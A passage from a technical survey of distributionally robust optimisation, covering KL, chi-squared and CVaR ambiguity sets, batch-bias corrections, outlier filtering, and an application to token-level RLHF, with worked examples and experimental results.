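where training learns α and the user chooses δ between 0 and 1. With s = (ℓ − α)/λ, an example's weight is exp(s)/(1 + δ exp(s)), which is always below 1/δ. As δ approaches zero, the objective approaches the KL one.

This replaces a bias that depends on the batch size with one that depends on δ. In the example with 1% rare examples, δ = 0.001 gives them 59% of the weight, close to the exact 60%. With δ = 0.1 the ratio cannot exceed 10, and they get 9.4%, hardly more than with the softmax in batches of ten. For convex losses, however, Gladin and colleagues bound the error after N steps by the sum of a term proportional to δ and one proportional to 1/(δ√N), which grows as δ shrinks. Balancing the two makes δ shrink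 like N^(−1/4), and the bound then falls at the same slow rate.

Their experiments show the same compromise. They trained a linear model with a squared loss on a housing dataset of 20,640 examples, using temperatures from 0.2 to 5 and batches of 10, 100 and 1,000. The new objective and the batch softmax performed comparably with batches of 1,000, but the new objective usually did better with smaller ones. Of the three values of δ tried, 0.001 worked best, because 0.1 left a visible approximation gap and 0.00001 slowed convergence.

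A second test used handwritten digits with 25% corrupted labels and an adversary that could also alter the images, subject to a penalty. The resulting objective is again the logarithm of an average of exponentials. With both penalty parameters at 1, training without the logarithm diverged in the first epoch at a learning rate of 0.001 and had to use 0.0001. It reached a final objective value of 0.81, compared with 0.50 for the new method with δ = 0.01. These values measure how well each method optimised the training objective, not robustness to a new distribution.

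### Keeping a running normaliser

The numerator of the gradient is a plain average, which a batch estimates without bias. Only the denominator causes the bias, and it is a single number. Qi, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore carry an estimate of it from one step to the next. They treat KL-penalised training as a compositional problem, meaning the minimisation of a function of an expectation. In its simplest form, the estimate s follows

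s ← (1 − β)s + β × (batch average of exp(ℓ/λ)),

and the gradient divides by s instead of by the batch's own normaliser.

With s at its correct value of 2.47, a batch of ten without a rare example has a total weight of 0.40 rather than 1, and a batch with one rare example has a total of 6.4. The rare examples now get the right 60% on average, but training takes many small steps and occasional large ones. The running estimate also lags behind the model. At β = 0.1, it is about as precise as an average over 19 batches if the parameters hardly move in the meantime. A smaller β reduces the noise but increases the lag.

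The 2020 method, COVER, corrects for the lag by evaluating each new sample at both the current and the previous parameters and adjusting the old estimate by the difference. Qi and colleagues apply the correction to the numerator as well, so each step requires two gradient computations. Memory use stays proportional to the number of model parameters. By contrast, a primal-dual method, which updates the adversary's weights by gradient ascent, must store one weight for each of the n examples. If it samples examples uniformly, its gradients can have up to n times the variance they would have if it sampled in proportion to those weights.

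COVER needs on the order of 1/ε^(3/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the expected squared gradient norm below ε. This holds for non-convex losses and with a constant batch size. Qi and colleagues also report that their restarted version, RECOVER, trained more than twice as fast as the baselines and saved days on a dataset of about 265,000 images. (P-DRO, in which a neural network acts as the adversary, also uses a running normaliser.)

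### Sampling the hard examples more often

Training can draw each example i with probability proportional to exp(ℓ_i/λ) instead of weighting a uniformly drawn batch. The ordinary, unweighted gradient of that batch is then an unbiased estimate of the robust objective's gradient. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren, 2020) avoids recomputing every loss at each step by calculating the probabilities from stored losses. The method updates an example's stored loss whenever it draws that example. It can also multiply the example's gradient by exp((new loss − stored loss)/λ), kept within fixed limits, to compensate for the outdated probability.

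The method adds very little memory or computation for a small dataset. With 268 brain scans, it needed 2,144 bytes of additional memory and about 0.006% of the time of a training step. But stored losses go out of date. At λ = 0.01, the value in the main brain-scan experiment, an example whose stored loss is 0.1 too low is about 22,000 times less likely to be drawn than it should be, ignoring the change in the normaliser. Its stored loss may then stay wrong for a long time, although the probabilities of neglected examples rise as the model improves on the currently hard ones. The method also relies on examples recurring, so it does not suit training that uses each example only once.

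Fidon and colleagues removed 99% of the 3s from a set of handwritten digits. At λ = 0.1, their method beat ERM by more than 15 percentage points on that digit in the unchanged test set. They then trained a standard segmentation network on brain tumours and tested it on 125 cases. The Dice score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 100 for a perfect match. With the better optimiser, the mean score for the enhancing part of the tumour rose from 73.0 under ERM to 74.5, and the interquartile range fell from 15.6 to 13.8. For the whole tumour, the mean was almost unchanged and the interquartile range widened from 5.4 to 5.9. At λ = 0.001, mean and median scores were below ERM's for every region.

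Fidon and colleagues prove that the method reaches a point with a small gradient if the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough. The proof covers plain gradient descent without the correction factor, but the best brain-scan results used momentum and the correction factor.

### Adjusting the temperature during training

A KL ball with a fixed radius κ also requires the temperature λ to change with the losses. Gradient descent on the dual raises λ when the tilted distribution is outside the ball and lowers it when the distribution is inside.

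Batch bias can reverse the direction of this update. In the example with 1% rare examples, the exact divergence at λ = 1 is 2.09, so with a radius of 1 the temperature should rise. But the divergence computed within batches of ten averages only 0.19, because most batches contain ten equal losses, and the average update lowers λ. Even at a temperature close to zero, the average within these batches is only 0.22, so λ would keep falling until it reached a lower limit. The effect is less extreme with real losses, which vary within every batch.

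The 2022 method of Qi and colleagues, SCDRO, updates λ and θ together and uses a running normaliser for both gradients. It keeps λ between a small λ₀ and λ₀ + C/κ, where C is a bound on the loss. For non-convex losses, its basic version needs of order 1/ε⁴ examples to bring the expected gradient measure below ε, and an accelerated version needs about 1/ε³. The batch size can stay constant and the cost of a step does not depend on n. (The difference from COVER's exponent comes from measuring the gradient norm rather than its square.)

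These rates omit constants that grow exponentially in C/λ₀. The bound on the variance of exp(ℓ/λ) is exp(2C/λ₀). The experiments used λ₀ = 0.001, so the bound would be exp(2000) even for a loss that never exceeds 1. The theory establishes how the error falls with the number of examples, but experiments are needed to show whether the method works in a realistic number of steps.

One experiment trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 after cutting half of the classes from 500 training images each to 100. The test set was balanced. All three methods in the table tried to solve the same KL-constrained problem, and the figures are mean test accuracies over five runs.

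| Method | κ = 0.01 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running normaliser (SCDRO) | 57.84% | 58.32% | 57.71% |
| Weights solved within each batch | 57.60% | 56.78% | 52.39% |
| Primal-dual | 57.31% | 55.85% | 48.72% |

The methods are almost equally accurate at the smallest radius, where the weights are nearly uniform, but differ by up to nine points at the largest. So much of what looks like an effect of the radius can come from the solver. However, Qi and colleagues compare accuracies rather than values of the robust objective, so higher accuracy does not prove that SCDRO found the worst-case optimum. On the corresponding version of CIFAR-10, the differences are at most about two points and do not grow steadily with the radius.

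### Fixing the temperature instead of the radius

The commonest shortcut is to choose a temperature τ by hand and minimise

τ log E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)].

This objective, often called the tilted risk, replaces the KL constraint with a penalty, so the adversary maximises E_q[ℓ] − τ KL(q||p) over all q. This removes the need to update λ, but the bias in the normaliser remains.

For any given model, the tilted distribution is the worst case in a KL ball of radius KL(q_τ||p). That radius changes as the model learns. In the previous section's three-group example, the radius at τ = 1 is 1.36. If training halves every loss, the radius falls to 0.23 and the mislabelled examples' share of the weight drops from 65% to 24%. Halving the losses again reduces the radius to 0.04.

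When the losses are close together compared with τ, the implied radius is approximately V/(2τ²), where V is their variance. As the losses become equal, V goes to zero, the weights become uniform, and the training step becomes an ERM step. The step is also close to ERM at the start of training if the classifier gives every class about the same probability, because every example then has nearly the same loss. The tilt is strongest in between, when the model has learned some examples but not others. A fixed temperature therefore sets how strongly the adversary reacts to a given difference in loss, but doesn't set a limit on how far it may reweight the data, as a fixed radius would.

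With a fixed radius, multiplying all the losses by the same positive constant doesn't change the weights, because λ changes in proportion. The adversary therefore stays equally strong late in training, even when the remaining differences in loss are small or mostly noise. In SCDRO, this stops once λ reaches its lower limit λ₀, after which SCDRO behaves like a method with a fixed temperature.

Qi and colleagues argue for the fixed radius because it finds a suitable temperature during training. They trained the last block of a pretrained network on two large image datasets with very uneven class sizes. On ImageNet-LT, the fixed radius reached 43.74% accuracy, ERM 43.36%, and two fixed-temperature methods 42.68% (RECOVER) and 43.44%. On iNaturalist 2018, the figures in the same order were 65.59%, 64.42%, 64.57% and 65.01%. The margins are small, and the comparison with RECOVER is not very demanding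 because its candidate temperatures were only 1, 50 and 100. At 50, an example with a loss 5 higher than another's gets only 11% more weight, which is close to ERM. A finer search over low temperatures might have narrowed the gap.

### The same tilt in language-model training

Language models often undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses with higher rewards. Training usually includes a KL penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference model. With a penalty weight τ, the ideal response distribution is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward/τ) and normalised. This is the same exponential tilt, but it applies to the model's own responses and does not guard against a change in the prompts or the preference data. Distributionally robust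 methods add an adversary that reweights the training losses.

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply this adversary to parts of responses. Their baseline, reinforced token optimisation (RTO), rewards the model for each token as well as for the whole response. They cut each response into at most eight spans, at tokens that the model had given a probability below 5%. A span's loss is the average training loss of its tokens. For every batch of 256 responses, they solve the KL problem with radius 0.01 over all the spans and use the resulting weights in the model update.

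The radius is small enough that a group of spans with 10% of the weight can reach at most about 14.5%, so the batch bias should be small too. The losses also differ from a classifier's. At the start of an update, a token's loss is minus its estimated advantage, which measures how much better the token is than the model's usual choice in that position. The tilt therefore gives more weight to spans that turned out worse than expected.

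The mathematics experiments used Llama3-8B and 10,000 training samples. The coding experiments used Qwen3-8B and 5,000 prompts. In the table, supervised fine-tuning means training directly on example answers. The method in the last column penalises the standard deviation of the span losses, with the penalty derived from a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | RTO | RTO with KL tilt | RTO with chi-squared penalty |
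|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 61.4 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K with a reasoning prompt | 64.8 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 63.6 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 17.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 24.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 84.76 | 87.80 | 85.37 | 88.41 |
| MBPP (code) | 69.40 | 60.60 | 70.20 | 69.00 |
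| LiveCodeBench (code) | 40.54 | 37.84 | 40.54 | 39.96 |

The paper's headline gain of 4.4 points on MATH-500 came from the chi-squared version. The KL version gained 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. Its largest gain over RTO, 9.6 points on MBPP, is mostly due to a weak baseline, since supervised fine-tuning alone scored 69.40. Adding the KL tilt to ordinary reinforcement learning without token rewards raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.2 to 77.0 but lowered it on MATH-500 from 17.0 to 15.8. Treating each response as a single span gave 76.8 on GSM8K and 18.6 on MATH-500, close to the full KL method's 77.3 and 18.8, so dividing responses into spans made little difference for the KL version.

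Jin and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed. In the mathematics experiments, the robust versions used half of RTO's initial penalty for moving away from the reference model and collected 512 responses at a time instead of 256. These changes could account for part of the gains. The KL guarantee also does not cover some of the tests. Reweighting responses to English questions cannot produce Spanish ones, so the gain of 1.6 points in Spanish is an empirical result about generalisation. The robust training took 17% longer than RTO.

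Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Jin and colleagues describe DrDPO, published in 2025 by Junkang Wu and co-authors, as a form of DPO that reweights the data to protect against noise. The direction of the tilt matters here. DPO's loss on a pair is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m measures how strongly the model favours the response labelled as preferred. Swapping the two labels changes m to −m and raises the loss by exactly m. If 10% of the pairs have swapped labels and the model favours the truly better response in every pair by a margin of 3, the worst-case tilt at τ = 1 gives the swapped pairs 69% of the weight. Weights proportional to exp(−ℓ/τ) would give them 0.6%, but those weights minimise E_q[ℓ] + τ KL(q||p) over q, so they represent a best case rather than a worst case. A tilt that protects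 against swapped labels therefore also reduces the weight of correctly labelled pairs that the model finds hard.

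## Other divergence balls and the limits of reweighting

A tilt that rises exponentially with the loss can put most of the weight on a few mislabelled examples. The worst case over another f-divergence ball is the minimum over λ and μ of μ + λκ + λ E_p[f*((ℓ − μ)/λ)], the dual from the first section. An example with loss ℓ gets a weight r equal to the slope of f* at (ℓ − μ)/λ, so the choice of f determines how fast the weights rise with the loss.

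Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work with the Cressie-Read family, in which a number k sets the growth of f:

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

For k > 1, the adversary's weights are proportional to max(ℓ − η, 0)^(1/(k−1)), where η is a threshold below which examples get no weight. At k = 2, f is ½(t − 1)², the chi-squared divergence, and the weights rise linearly above the threshold. Some papers omit the factor ½, which doubles the radius of the same ball. The divergence approaches KL as k falls towards 1, and the weights become exponential. As k grows, the weights approach a step function, and if the radius grows suitably with k, the limit is CVaR, with a weight of 1/α above the threshold and 0 below it.

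Minimising over λ leaves a problem in η alone. With k* = k/(k − 1), the worst case is the minimum over η of

η + (1 + k(k − 1)κ)^(1/k) × (E_p[max(ℓ − η, 0)^k*])^(1/k*).

For CVaR this becomes η + E_p[max(ℓ − η, 0)]/α. Every ball in the family therefore penalises some average of the losses above a threshold, and k determines how heavily that average weights the largest losses.

### Three adversaries on the same data

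The three-group example has a majority (85% of the data, loss 0.2), a minority (10%, loss 1.5) and mislabelled examples (5%, loss 4). To compare the sets fairly, we make each one just large enough to contain every subpopulation that makes up at least 10% of the data. This requires a radius of log 10 = 2.30 for KL, a radius of (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 for chi-squared, and α = 0.1 for CVaR.

| Set | Majority | Minority | Mislabelled | Weight on a mislabelled example | Worst-case loss |
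|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | 7% | 5% | 88% | 17.5 | 3.60 |
| Chi-squared ball | 0% | 33% | 67% | 13.3 | 3.17 |
| CVaR | 0% | 50% | 50% | 10 | 2.75 |

Even with CVaR's cap of 10 on every weight, half of the training signal still comes from wrong labels.

The differences are larger for rarer outliers. If 0.1% of the examples have an extreme loss and the rest have none, the KL adversary can raise their share to 43%, the chi-squared adversary to about 10%, and the CVaR adversary to 1%.

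The same ordering holds for heavy-tailed losses. The worst case over a Cressie-Read ball with k > 1 is finite if the loss has a finite moment of order k*. The chi-squared worst case is therefore finite if the variance is finite, and CVaR needs only a finite mean. For the earlier Pareto loss, whose KL worst case is infinite, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.23, and the chi-squared worst case at radius 4.5 is at most 4.10.

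That last figure comes from a bound for the chi-squared ball in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026). The worst-case loss is at most the mean loss plus √(2κ) standard deviations. The bound is exact as long as the corresponding weights are all non-negative, which in the three-group example holds up to a radius of about 3.85. The same formula is thus exact for chi-squared over a wide range of radii, but only a small-radius approximation for KL.

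### The statistical cost of a larger adversary

Protecting against rare events requires data about them. Duchi and Namkoong quantify this requirement for bounded losses and a fixed radius. For k > 1, the worst-case loss of the model trained on n examples exceeds the best attainable by an amount of order n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove lower bounds that match this rate in n.

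A simple example shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the loss is M with probability 1/n and zero otherwise. About 37% of samples of size n contain no example with the high loss. The adversary can multiply the probability of the high loss by w as long as w^k/n stays below a constant, so w can be of order n^(1/k). The high loss then adds about M × n^(1/k − 1) = M × n^(−1/k*) to the worst-case loss, and a learner whose sample doesn't contain it cannot account for it.

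For chi-squared, k* is 2 and the rate is the usual 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as much data. It takes eight times as much at k = 1.5 and 32 times as much at k = 1.25. The theorem excludes KL (k = 1), but the same calculation suggests a much slower rate. With n = 10,000 and a radius of 1, an event of probability 1/n can add 16% of M to the worst case over a KL ball, but only 1.4% over a chi-squared ball.

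The rate depends on the model's complexity, measured by the number of functions needed to approximate every possible loss function uniformly well. This number can be infinite even for simple classifiers. Zhou and Liu give the example of classifiers that label an interval of the real line 1 and everything else 0. Their alternative bound covers such cases, but it shrinks only like n^(−1/(2k*)), which is n^(−1/4) for chi-squared. It is an upper bound, so the slower rate doesn't mean that learning is slower.

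### Smaller batches suffice for CVaR

A cap on the weights also reduces the batch bias that affects KL. In the earlier case, where 1% of examples were rare, softmax weighting in batches of ten gave them 9% of the weight instead of 60%. For CVaR at α = 0.1, their exact share is 10%, and batches of ten give them 9.6% on average, because CVaR selects the highest loss in each batch.

The batch still has to be large compared with 1/α. At α = 0.01, the exact adversary puts all its weight on the rare examples. Batches of ten again give them 9.6%, and batches of 1,000 give them 88%.

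*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) bounds this bias for losses between 0 and B. The table omits constants and some logarithmic factors. Its last column gives the number of gradient evaluations the paper's best method needs to come within ε of the optimum for convex losses.

| Objective | Bias with batches of size b | Gradient evaluations |
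|---|---|---|
| CVaR | B/√(αb) | 1/(αε²) |
| Chi-squared penalty with multiplier λ | B²/(λb) | 1/(λε²) |
| Chi-squared ball of radius κ | B√((1 + κ)/b) | κ/ε³ |

None of these counts depends on the size of the training set or the number of parameters. Levy and colleagues prove that the counts for CVaR and the chi-squared penalty are the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The chi-squared ball is harder because the variance of its batch gradient does not necessarily fall as the batch grows, so their method for the ball solves penalised problems over a series of ranges for λ and keeps the best result. The known lower bound for the ball is κ/ε², so a faster method may exist.

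The best rates rely on a correction for batch bias. Most steps use a small batch. Occasionally the method draws a much larger one, compares its gradient with those of its two halves, and scales up the difference to compensate for how rarely this happens. On average, this gives the gradient of a large batch with a fraction of the computation.

In the experiments, however, the corrected gradients were so noisy that ordinary batches worked better. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet and a mixture of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits. The table shows the minutes needed to get within 2% of the best training objective with a chi-squared penalty.

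| Batch size | ImageNet | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 850 | Not reached |
| 50 | 116 | 24 |
| 500 | 29 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 16.5 | 4.4 |
| Whole training set | 380 | 37 |

The bias was much smaller than the worst-case bounds allow. It was already slight at a batch size of 10 for most objectives, but not for the chi-squared ball on the digits. Small batches on ImageNet take a long time partly because of computing overhead.

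### Can reweighting change a classifier's decisions?

Solving the robust problem accurately does not guarantee a more robust classifier. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) argue that training against an f-divergence ball produces the classifier that is best for the training distribution. They rely on three theorems with different premises.

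Theorem 1 extends Hu and Hong's result for KL balls to all f-divergences. With the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, the worst-case error rate ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case rate is below 100%.

To prove this for a finite f, let e be a classifier's ordinary error rate. Replace the adversary's weights on the misclassified examples by their average, and do the same for the correctly classified ones. The expected loss stays the same and, because f is convex, the divergence does not rise. The adversary's choice therefore comes down to a new error rate s, with divergence

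D(s, e) = e f(s/e) + (1 − e) f((1 − s)/(1 − e)).

Let s < 1 be the worst-case error rate for e. Then D(s, e) = κ, since otherwise the adversary could raise s further. Now consider a classifier with a higher ordinary error rate e′. If e′ ≥ s, its worst case is above s because the adversary can always raise an error rate that is below 100%. If e′ lies between e and s, write e′ = te + (1 − t)s with 0 < t < 1. D is convex in its second argument and D(s, s) = 0, so D(s, e′) ≤ tκ < κ. The adversary can therefore raise the error rate above s in this case too.

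Once the worst-case error rate reaches 100%, it no longer distinguishes between classifiers. With the three sets in the first table, this happens at an ordinary error rate of 10%, so a classifier that is wrong on 12% of the data has the same worst case as one that is wrong on 30%. Choosing a setting such as the regularisation strength by the worst-case error rate is therefore no better than choosing it by ordinary accuracy.

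The theorem holds because the adversary can pick out misclassified examples wherever they are. Suppose one classifier is wrong on half of a group that makes up 10% of the data and makes no other errors, while another is wrong on 6% of every group. Their ordinary error rates are 5% and 6%, so the first classifier's worst-case error is no higher than the second's under any f-divergence ball. Anyone concerned about the group would choose the second. Hu and colleagues propose restricting the adversary to reweighting whole groups, which makes the objective sensitive to how errors are spread across groups.

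Theorem 1 applies when the test measures the worst-case error rate over the entire ball. It does not cover the error rate on a particular group, or training with a graded loss, as happens in practice.

### Unrestricted models and steeper losses

Theorem 2 shows that at least one solution of the robust training problem makes the same predictions as the training distribution's Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each input. The theorem assumes that the true training distribution is known, that f is differentiable, and that the model can represent any measurable function. The loss must also be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising it without restrictions on the model yields the Bayes classifier. The logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses meet this condition.

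The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robust model predicts label b for some inputs although label a is more probable. With a calibrated loss, this happens only if the adversary gave b more weight than a. But the model's loss is higher when the true label is a, so the adversary could increase the expected loss by moving a little weight from b to a. This also brings the two weights closer together, and by convexity the divergence does not rise. The adversary's original weights were therefore not the worst case.

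Robustness can make a model less confident. Suppose a single input has label 1 with probability 70%, and the model minimises the log loss. ERM predicts 70%. A KL ball of radius 0.023 lets the adversary lower the probability of label 1 to 60%, so the robust model predicts 60%. From a radius of 0.087 onwards it predicts 50%, and no radius makes it prefer label 0.

The premise of unlimited flexibility does not hold for real models. A linear classifier cannot choose its prediction separately for each input, so it must trade errors in one region against errors in another, and reweighting changes that trade. Zhou and Liu describe one of their bounds as consistent with Theorem 2, because the robust model's ordinary loss approaches the best possible one as k grows. But they keep the radius fixed in that limit, and the ball shrinks until it contains only the training distribution, so the agreement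 has little bearing on large balls.

Theorem 3 applies to models with a single real-valued output, including binary classifiers, and allows limited models and finite samples. Under the theorem, every stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. A loss is steeper than ℓ if its derivative is h(ℓ) times the derivative of ℓ, for some non-constant, non-negative, non-decreasing function h. The adversary's weight at the robust solution serves as h because it depends only on the loss and does not fall as the loss rises.

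For a KL ball with temperature λ, the steeper loss is proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). If ℓ is the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a correct prediction, then at λ = 1 the steeper loss is 1 + exp(−m), which is the exponential loss plus a constant. For a chi-squared ball, the steeper loss is proportional to max(ℓ − η, 0)².

Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training, like ERM with any calibrated loss, aims at the best classifier for the training distribution and becomes more sensitive to outliers. For limited models, this conclusion goes further than the theorem supports. Two calibrated losses lead to the same decisions when the model is unrestricted, but a linear classifier can have different boundaries under the logistic and exponential losses. The steeper loss also depends on the robust solution, so the theorem describes that solution without showing that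 ordinary training would have found it.

The steeper loss is also not always calibrated. For calibration, Hu and colleagues require that an example on the decision boundary keep a positive weight, which it always does under KL. With two classes and the log loss, such an example has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. In the three-group example, the CVaR threshold is 1.5, so a boundary example gets no weight and the condition fails. An example whose correct label gets a probability of 30% is misclassified, but it has no influence on training because its loss of 1.20 is below the threshold.

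In regression, the training loss is often also the test loss, so a steeper loss can provide the robustness that the objective is meant to give. It helps only when the model is misspecified or the data mix different populations. Duchi and Namkoong show that if a linear model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true parameters minimise both the average squared loss and the worst case for every f-divergence. The solutions differ when populations are mixed. If 90% of the data have mean 0 and 10% have mean 10, with the same noise, ERM estimates the overall mean of 1. As α approaches zero, the CVaR estimate moves towards 5, the value that minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, without using group labels.

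### What happened to groups in experiments

Hu and colleagues tested their argument on eight datasets with regularised linear classifiers and a KL ball of radius 0.5. KL-robust training had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM on all eight, for example 30.8% against 25.2% on satellite images. They also measured the worst-case error rate when only the proportions of classes could change and, on four of the datasets, when only the proportions of subcategories could change. KL-robust training was worse than ERM in nine of these twelve tests, equal in one and better in two. When they measured cross-entropy instead of error rate, each method did best on the objective it minimised.

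Duchi and Namkoong obtained better results for a hidden group. They replaced up to 10% of the handwritten digits in a training set with typed ones and trained a linear classifier on features from a neural network. The table gives error rates on typed test digits, first for ERM and then for a chi-squared ball of radius 50.

| Typed share in training | All typed digits | Digit 9 | Digit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
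| 0% | 17.35% → 16.78% | 30.12% → 25.98% | 35.63% → 38.39% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% → 10.40% | 21.95% → 17.03% | 21.06% → 14.27% |
| 1% | 6.01% → 5.18% | 10.73% → 5.81% | 7.97% → 7.97% |
| 10% | 2.10% → 0.61% | 3.44% → 0.59% | 1.77% → 0.39% |

Across the radii tried, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. A ball of radius 50 contains every subpopulation with a share of at least 1/101, so it covers the typed digits alone in the last two rows but not in the first two. When the training data contains no typed digits, reweighting cannot produce them, and the ball does not guarantee the small overall gain in that row.

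In a second experiment, with 120 dog breeds, accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% to 17%, counting a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the top five. But average accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that robust training acted partly as a regulariser, so the result is weak evidence that it trades accuracy on easy classes for accuracy on hard ones.

The results of Levy and colleagues lie in between. On the digits, robust training reduced the worst subgroup's log loss by 17.5% to 27% with negligible harm to the average, but improved its accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about four points, while average accuracy fell by about one point and average loss rose by up to 10%. They conclude that the benefits appear mainly in continuous measures such as log loss.

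These findings show that an f-divergence ball can improve accuracy on a group, but they do not establish when it will. The experiments differ in data, divergence and radius, and Hu and colleagues suggest that outliers may explain their own poor results.

### Removing outliers before reweighting

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) applied CVaR and chi-squared training to large real datasets with subpopulation shift. Both methods performed relatively poorly and were very unstable during training. Zhai and colleagues identify sensitivity to outliers as one direct cause.

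Their method, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), assumes that a fraction ε of the training data may be outliers. At each update it drops the worst-fitting examples and applies the adversary to the rest. Dropping those examples amounts to choosing a distribution that favours the model, whereas the adversary then chooses an unfavourable one. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimising for the best distribution in a set recovers many of the estimators statisticians use against outliers.

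In the three-group example, the result depends on how well ε matches the share of mislabelled examples. The table uses CVaR at α = 0.1 on the remaining data.

| Fraction removed | Majority | Minority | Mislabelled | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.75 |
| 2% | 0% | 69% | 31% | 2.27 |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 44% | 56% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |

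Training concentrates entirely on the minority at 5%, but at 15% the filter also removes the minority, which is the group that training was meant to protect.

Zhai and colleagues report that DORO improved the performance and stability of DRO on large modern datasets, and they prove guarantees for the refined objective. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the DORO algorithm has no convergence proof and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean. It also criticises the theory for relying on unusual assumptions about the moments of the loss, which can give worse error rates than established methods when there is no distribution shift.

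A filter based on loss can fail in high dimensions. For example, 90% of the points might come from a 100-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance in every direction, and the other 10% might lie at a single point 9 units from the centre. The Gaussian points are typically about 10 units from the centre, so removing the 10% of points with the largest squared distance removes mostly valid data. The outliers still pull the estimated mean about 1 unit towards them.

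The same kind of filter can also be used before optimising other robust objectives. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds one to a Bayesian method that models aversion to uncertainty without an explicit worst case, because that method also tends to overemphasise outliers.

Outliers can also first appear after deployment, which calls for a different ambiguity set. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of changing a distribution. CVaR corresponds to deleting low-loss data and rescaling the rest. Huber contamination, a standard model in robust statistics, instead mixes in a fraction ε of arbitrary data, so the worst-case expected loss is (1 − ε) times the mean loss plus ε times the highest possible loss. It is infinite if the loss has no upper limit.

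Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the contamination to a region that holds most of the data and bound the contribution of the remaining tail separately. They choose the region using held-out data. With 1,000 held-out points and 95% confidence, their method can certify at most about 95.7% of the probability as lying inside the region. Unlike an adversary that only reweights the training sample, this one can use points in the region that the sample does not contain.

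### Models that fit every training example

Large models can often reduce the loss on every training example almost to zero. The expected loss is then also near zero under any reweighting of the sample, so the training objective stays low even when the model does worse on new examples from one group.

Reweighting may not affect which model training reaches. One example is a linear model with more parameters than examples and linearly independent inputs, trained on squared loss by gradient descent from zero. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so the parameters always remain a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits all the examples exactly. If training achieves a perfect fit, it therefore reaches this solution whatever the weights, even if an adversary changes them at every step.

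Under the logistic loss, a linear classifier's parameters keep growing once it separates the classes. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that, for a small enough learning rate, the weighted training loss goes to zero if the example weights converge to positive values. When margins are large, each example contributes about q·exp(−m) to the loss, where q is its weight and m its margin. Multiplying q by 100 therefore has the same effect as reducing m by log 100, or about 4.6. Once the margins are in the hundreds, a shift of 4.6 hardly changes the direction of the decision boundary.

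Weights matter again if training stops before a perfect fit or penalises large parameters. Suppose two examples have perpendicular inputs of length one and weights of 0.9 and 0.1. After 5 units of training time with very small steps, 1% of the first example's initial error remains and 61% of the second's. With equal weights, 8% of each remains. A penalty on the squared size of the parameters has a similar effect. With a coefficient of 0.1, the model reaches 90% of the first target value and 50% of the second under the original weights, and 83% of both under equal weights. Without the penalty, it reaches 100% of both under either weighting.

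In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to minimise loss on the worst of several known groups. They found that regularising the networks with a stronger penalty than usual or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

The argument about perfect fits holds exactly only for linear models. A neural network's features change during training, so the weights placed on examples early in training can influence which of many perfect fits it reaches. The group-level gains in the digit, dog-breed and ImageNet experiments came from linear classifiers with a penalty or limit on the size of their parameters, so they do not show what reweighting alone would achieve in a large network trained to fit all its data.

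## Moment, Wasserstein and other metric sets

If a model fits every training example, reweighting those examples can hardly raise its loss, but moving probability to new points can. Moment sets, Wasserstein balls and balls based on an integral probability metric (IPM) all allow such moves, and each limits the adversary differently.

### Moment sets

A data point z = (x, y) has d coordinates. The mean-covariance set contains every distribution q with E_q[z] = μ and E_q[(z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ] = Σ. Scarf's newsvendor problem uses the one-dimensional case.

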